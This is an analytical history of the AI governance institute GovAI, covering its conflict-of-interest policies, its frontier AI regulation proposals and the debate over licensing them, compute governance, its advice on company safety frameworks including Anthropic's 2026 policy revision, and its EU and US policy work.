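The worry about companies came up as soon as GovAI announced it was leaving Oxford. A commenter pointed out that Alphabet owns DeepMind, that regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, and that a DeepMind employee was about to co-lead an institute that studies regulation. Markus Anderljung replied for GovAI that its policy work had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. He said that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, for instance if GovAI ranked companies by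 how responsible they were. He also wanted a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia.

The reply only partly answers the objection. An institute that rarely criticises companies may be neutral, or it may be avoiding trouble with its friends, and its publications would look much the same either way. Recusal applies to decisions that someone has raised, so it can't do much about a critical paper that nobody proposes.

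The first advisory board had closer ties to AI developers than Anderljung's rule might suggest. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on OpenAI's board until late 2023. A fourth member, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, and the fifth, the philosopher Toby Ord, held no post at any of these organizations. Their board seats didn't make Toner and McCauley defenders of OpenAI, however, and both were among the directors who voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

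Dafoe and Cotra left when the formal board took over in 2024. GovAI vetted dozens of candidates and replaced them with two academics, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It described the departures as part of the change of structure and didn't mention conflicts of interest, but their leaving removed the main funder's employee and the DeepMind executive from the board. Ord has since left too. The four directors listed in GovAI's *Team* are Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner, none of whom has a post at an AI developer. Dafoe remains an affiliate, as do three other people at Google DeepMind.

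GovAI's policy on company money has become a little clearer over time. An early version ruled out funding from "private companies", and the same commenter asked whether this included companies listed on the stock market. In the published version, GovAI says that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations" and will refuse any gift that it believes might compromise its independence. The word "currently" leaves open the possibility of accepting such donations later, and the commenter had already warned that the hope of future money can influence people. The policy is also out of date. It still names Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor and Dafoe as chair of the advisory board, although both arrangements ended in 2024.

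Refusing donations does not stop GovAI's staff and fellows from taking jobs at AI companies. Anne le Roux, who helped to set up the independent GovAI, left in 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and Bluemke later joined Anthropic too. Former fellows have joined Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which GovAI lists among the places where its alumni have worked.

By GovAI's theory of impact, these moves are successes. AI companies make many of the decisions GovAI hopes to improve, and an employee can object to a plan months before outsiders hear about it. Dafoe gave much the same reason for his own move. The company would have filled the post in any case, perhaps with someone who cared less about the risks.

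But the moves also give researchers a reason to go easy on the companies. A fellow who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may not want to spend the summer writing an attack on it, and recusal rules don't cover a hope the fellow never mentions. Staff may find it awkward to criticise a former colleague's employer. A company that hires a capable governance expert also gets someone who can help it win arguments with regulators, whatever she intended when she joined.

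Both accounts can be true of the same person, and which matters more depends largely on what the alumni do in these jobs. GovAI publishes the names of employers but not how many alumni work at each or in what roles. In reply to a commenter, Clay estimated that about 30 of the people in his data, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. His data cover nine fellowships, several of them more technical than GovAI's, so GovAI's share could be higher or lower. GovAI could use its new database to publish its share and describe the work these alumni do.

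People also move from companies into government. Jade Leung helped found and lead GovAI, later worked for OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She is close to the kind of expert Dafoe had in mind in 2020, one whom a head of government trusts. She also advises the government on an industry that includes her former employer.

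## The turn to frontier AI policy, 2022 to 2026

On 1 August 2022, GovAI announced a Policy Team of three people. Markus Anderljung led it, Jonas Schuett studied how AI companies should govern themselves, and Lennart Heim studied computing hardware. Their job was to work out what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The announcement came almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most governments still had little interest in near-term AI policy.

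The team still planned with the long run in mind. GovAI said it might, for example, start from a good outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and reason backwards to a recommendation for today. Or it might ask what to do now in case the United States one day spends as much on AI as it did on the Apollo programme. Its first three bets were regulation, corporate governance and compute governance. The team would do a little advising and advocacy, but expected to "lean heavily on other actors" for that.

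Dafoe wrote in a 2020 footnote that written answers would matter more once governance problems became clear and urgent. The Policy Team was in effect a bet that this was starting to happen. In the interview *Markus Anderljung on the AI policy landscape*, Anderljung advised people who want to influence AI labs to look for a problem that the labs already have or will soon face.

GovAI's mission statement changed too. At its relaunch in October 2021, GovAI said it was building "a global research community" to help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI. In its report on 2023, it wrote of "helping key institutions make better decisions", and by the 2025 report the mission was to help "decision-makers". The change was less sharp than it looks, since GovAI's website already mentioned advising decision-makers in 2019. But the organisation did change in 2024, when policy stopped being one team's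 speciality. GovAI replaced the separate Policy Team with a set of workstreams and made Anderljung director of both policy and research.

### Advice to governments in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 about 50 practices that companies trying to build human-level AI might adopt to reduce risk. Fifty-one replied. On average, 85.2% of them agreed with each practice, and all but one practice had majority support. Almost all (98%) wanted companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit them. The least popular practice was notifying rivals before releasing a powerful model.

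The survey gave a simple account of how such a list could become law. Companies try different practices, the best ones become customary, standards bodies write them down, and legislators make the standards compulsory. Schuett and colleagues mainly wanted to help the best practices become customary.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers admitted that they had probably favoured experts they knew, and about half of those who replied worked at AI labs. The statements were also abstract, so a company could agree that it should assess a model's risks before release and still object to every specific way of doing so. Lab employees agreed with the list more than academics did overall, but they agreed less with notifying a government before deployment, scoring 0.5 on a scale from -2 to 2 against the academics' 1.5. With so few respondents, that difference was not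 statistically significant. GovAI reported that it shared the results widely with policymakers in the EU and UK, but this does not show that the results influenced them.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a bolder proposal, that governments should regulate "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. It gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. The paper called for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and reporting rules that let regulators see what companies are building. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

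GovAI has a reasonable record of who used the paper. Witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of Congress. One was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who appeared before the Senate the month the paper came out. The interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety also cited it. So the paper reached people legislators were listening to. The citations don't show that any legislator changed their mind, though, and Bengio had many reasons of his own to favour regulation.

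GovAI was closest to policy decisions in Britain, which held the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That July, GovAI suggested in a post that the summit might be a fleeting chance to bring China into global AI governance. China did attend, though GovAI doesn't claim the credit. GovAI also wrote memos for officials, lent staff to the technology department and gave remarks at the summit. This work probably mattered more than the published papers, but it is harder to assess, because GovAI doesn't explain in its summary of the year what the memos recommended or what officials did with them. The department certainly used work done by the staff on loan, but they did it alongside civil servants, so outsiders can't separate the two contributions.

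### The case against licensing

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard published a long reply within days, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), in which he compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safety must deny the public access to the model itself and allow them only a restricted service. People inside the licensed companies would keep full access. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, those companies could end up stronger than the governments supposed to control them. Howard wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses instead and leave open-source developers free, so that many more people could find threats and build defences.

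Anderljung and colleagues had thanked Howard for his feedback, and they expressed a milder version of his worry in their paper. They warned that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, that governments could abuse it, and that a regulator that depends on industry's expertise may come to favour industry. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

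These caveats don't fully answer Howard. The paper recommends a power to stop companies from abusing their dominance, but a regulator would struggle to use that power against a company whose technology it can't build or fully understand. Howard's argument also has a weak point. He claimed that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, yet he also argued that models are easy to steal. If they are, a rule that applies only to use comes too late, and the government has good reason to care about a company's security during training.

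Other critics doubted that licensing would work. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that attempts to stop powerful models from spreading benefit only the incumbents. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found several problems with applying drug-style approval to frontier AI, including the difficulty of defining the product. Anderljung and colleagues had already faced the same difficulty, and none of the definitions they considered fully satisfied them. One option was to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies would know beforehand whether the rule applied, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models below the threshold.

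Howard also pointed out that many of the authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Eight of the 24 listed an AI developer among their affiliations, twice as many as listed GovAI. Two of the eight, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, had earlier worked on AI governance at Oxford. These affiliations make it harder to present the paper as independent advice, especially since its proposal might have protected some of the authors' employers from competition, but they don't make its argument wrong. The paper also states that none of the authors necessarily endorsed all of it.

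GovAI's later research gave more room to both flexibility and defence. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, compared broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, with detailed rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. It recommended choosing a point between the two for each requirement and changing it as knowledge improves. This helps with the danger of freezing bad rules into law, which the 2023 paper had raised, but it does little about concentrated power. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Heim, Anderljung and others, comes closer to Howard's position. It argued that restricting models becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. It called for society to get better at avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and repairing the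 damage. However, it proposed this as a complement to restrictions, whereas Howard wanted it largely as a replacement.

### Compute as a lever

Howard thought limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. GovAI had put a good deal of work into the possibility that such limits could be enforced. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a large report to which Heim and Anderljung contributed, explains why hardware attracts regulators. A government can detect a big data centre, count its chips and deny somebody access to them, but it can't easily do the same with data or algorithms. Hardware is also easier to regulate because very few companies make the most advanced chips.

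The report also lists drawbacks, including threats to privacy and further centralisation of power. Related GovAI research found that cheaper training lets more groups reproduce what the leaders could do earlier, and also helps the biggest spenders stay ahead. A threshold might therefore still cover the most capable models while dangerous abilities that only the leading models once had spread to models below it. Anderljung and colleagues had accepted in 2023 that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments would have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting society.

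GovAI researchers also proposed in a paper that cloud companies check who their largest customers are, as banks do. GovAI noted that the American government was exploring such measures, but it linked to an official document from January 2021, which predates the paper. The paper therefore didn't give officials the idea, though it may have helped them design the checks.

### Advice to companies

Laws take years to pass, and by 2024 several AI companies had published voluntary safety frameworks. A framework sets out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, more companies promised to write one. GovAI researchers produced a rubric for grading the frameworks and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In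 one template, a developer argues that its model isn't good enough at hacking to add much risk. That argument fails once the model becomes good at hacking, so a company that relies on it needs another argument ready.

In November 2024, GovAI and the institute held a conference on the frameworks, with 100 participants and presentations on 51 papers. GovAI also gave some companies private feedback on their drafts in 2024 and 2025. It has not said in its annual reports which companies it advised or what they changed as a result.

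Private advice can also lend a company legitimacy. A company that has consulted GovAI can tell a regulator that independent experts have seen its framework, whether or not it followed their advice. GovAI could reduce the problem by publishing its comments afterwards, though some companies might then stop sending drafts.

A change at Anthropic in 2026 shows how little influence outside advice has on a voluntary rule. The previous year, GovAI researchers had examined policies that let a company judge its risks relative to its competitors', and raised concerns about companies weakening their safeguards in response to a rival's release. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and made much of it depend on what other companies do. The new policy drops the old one's implied commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable, and turns some of the strictest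 security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Nine days later, GovAI published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They became more positive on reflection. The old policy had contained an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. But they wrote that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its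 own homework", and that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

The blogger thezvi judged the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. This is a serious objection to the GovAI verdict. Being honest now is better than continuing a false promise, but it doesn't compensate someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that promise. Williams and Freund acknowledged the loss of trust, and thought Anthropic could regain it only by keeping to the new policy.

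Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and its changelog shows four further versions between April and July. Researchers can criticise each version and sometimes improve it, but they can't stop a company from changing its policy. Williams and Freund noted that the new risk reports seem to contain roughly the information that California and the EU now expect from AI companies. That part of the policy therefore no longer depends entirely on Anthropic's goodwill.

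### Drafting rules for the EU

In 2024 Anderljung, who had helped write GovAI's 2020 submission to the European Commission, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with systemic risk. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that make the most powerful models, and the code describes how they can meet them. According to GovAI, other staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the Commission's research centre, and Alan Chan began engaging with a separate code on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

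A GovAI researcher had a more direct part in writing rules in this case than in the other two. The case also resembles Dafoe's example of a moment when the text itself matters, because lawyers will argue over the code's exact words. The account of Anderljung's role comes from GovAI, which doesn't identify the provisions he shaped. A vice-chair works with other drafters and must deal with comments from companies and governments, so the finished code is weak evidence of any one person's views.

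The code also completes the path that the 2023 survey described. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, eleven other companies followed, and Williams and Freund write that these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. On this evidence, GovAI's work on voluntary frameworks was sensible even though companies could abandon them, because legislators borrowed from them. Howard's supporters could object that the companies wrote the frameworks on which their own regulation was based, and that GovAI helped to improve them.

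### London, Washington and the agenda for 2026

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025, partly to be nearer to policymakers. That November, the government's AI minister spoke at an event there. The research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year.

The bigger shift has been towards the United States. GovAI spent relatively little time on American policymakers in 2024, but by mid-2026 it had six researchers on US policy and hoped to expand, potentially to dozens of staff. It advertised for a *Head of US Policy* who would be an "honest broker" to officials of all views and wouldn't argue for conclusions chosen in advance. Its list of questions about regulation now includes which existing rules governments may need to amend or remove. This stance should help GovAI work with both parties. It also makes it harder to publish a proposal as pointed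 as the 2023 one on licensing, although in 2025 GovAI researchers did recommend a flexible new regulator for advanced AI in Britain.

Much of the new research is an attempt to quantify disputed claims. The risk management team, under Jonas Freund (who earlier published as Jonas Schuett), studies how companies can comply with the new laws. The threat modelling team estimates how much harm AI could do. In a December 2025 report, its first leader, Luca Righetti, considered a scenario in which AI helped an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five expert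 forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar middle estimates, but with wide uncertainty. Officials can still compare 12,000 deaths a year with the cost of a safeguard, and critics can see which assumptions to challenge.

Economic research has also grown. GovAI researchers and their co-authors estimated that language models can directly help with 17% of the tasks in the average American company, and with 47% if companies partly build the models into their software. These estimates are not forecasts of job losses, so another GovAI project measures how well workers in different occupations could adapt. In October 2026, GovAI published a survey of 185 officials, which found that most government workers use AI daily for routine tasks but that distrust of its accuracy and security limits wider use.

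GovAI still pursues several of Dafoe's long-range questions within this more practical programme. In his 2018 agenda, he imagined a lab close to superhuman AI, and GovAI's front page now prominently features work on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and compresses years of progress into months. GovAI continues to study whether outsiders can tell if a system is safe, through research on independent evaluators and the access they need. It also studies rivalry between the United States and China, and possible forms of cooperation. Ideal governance is the part of the 2018 agenda that has faded most. None of the eight focus areas on GovAI's website directly addresses what everyone would build if they managed to cooperate.
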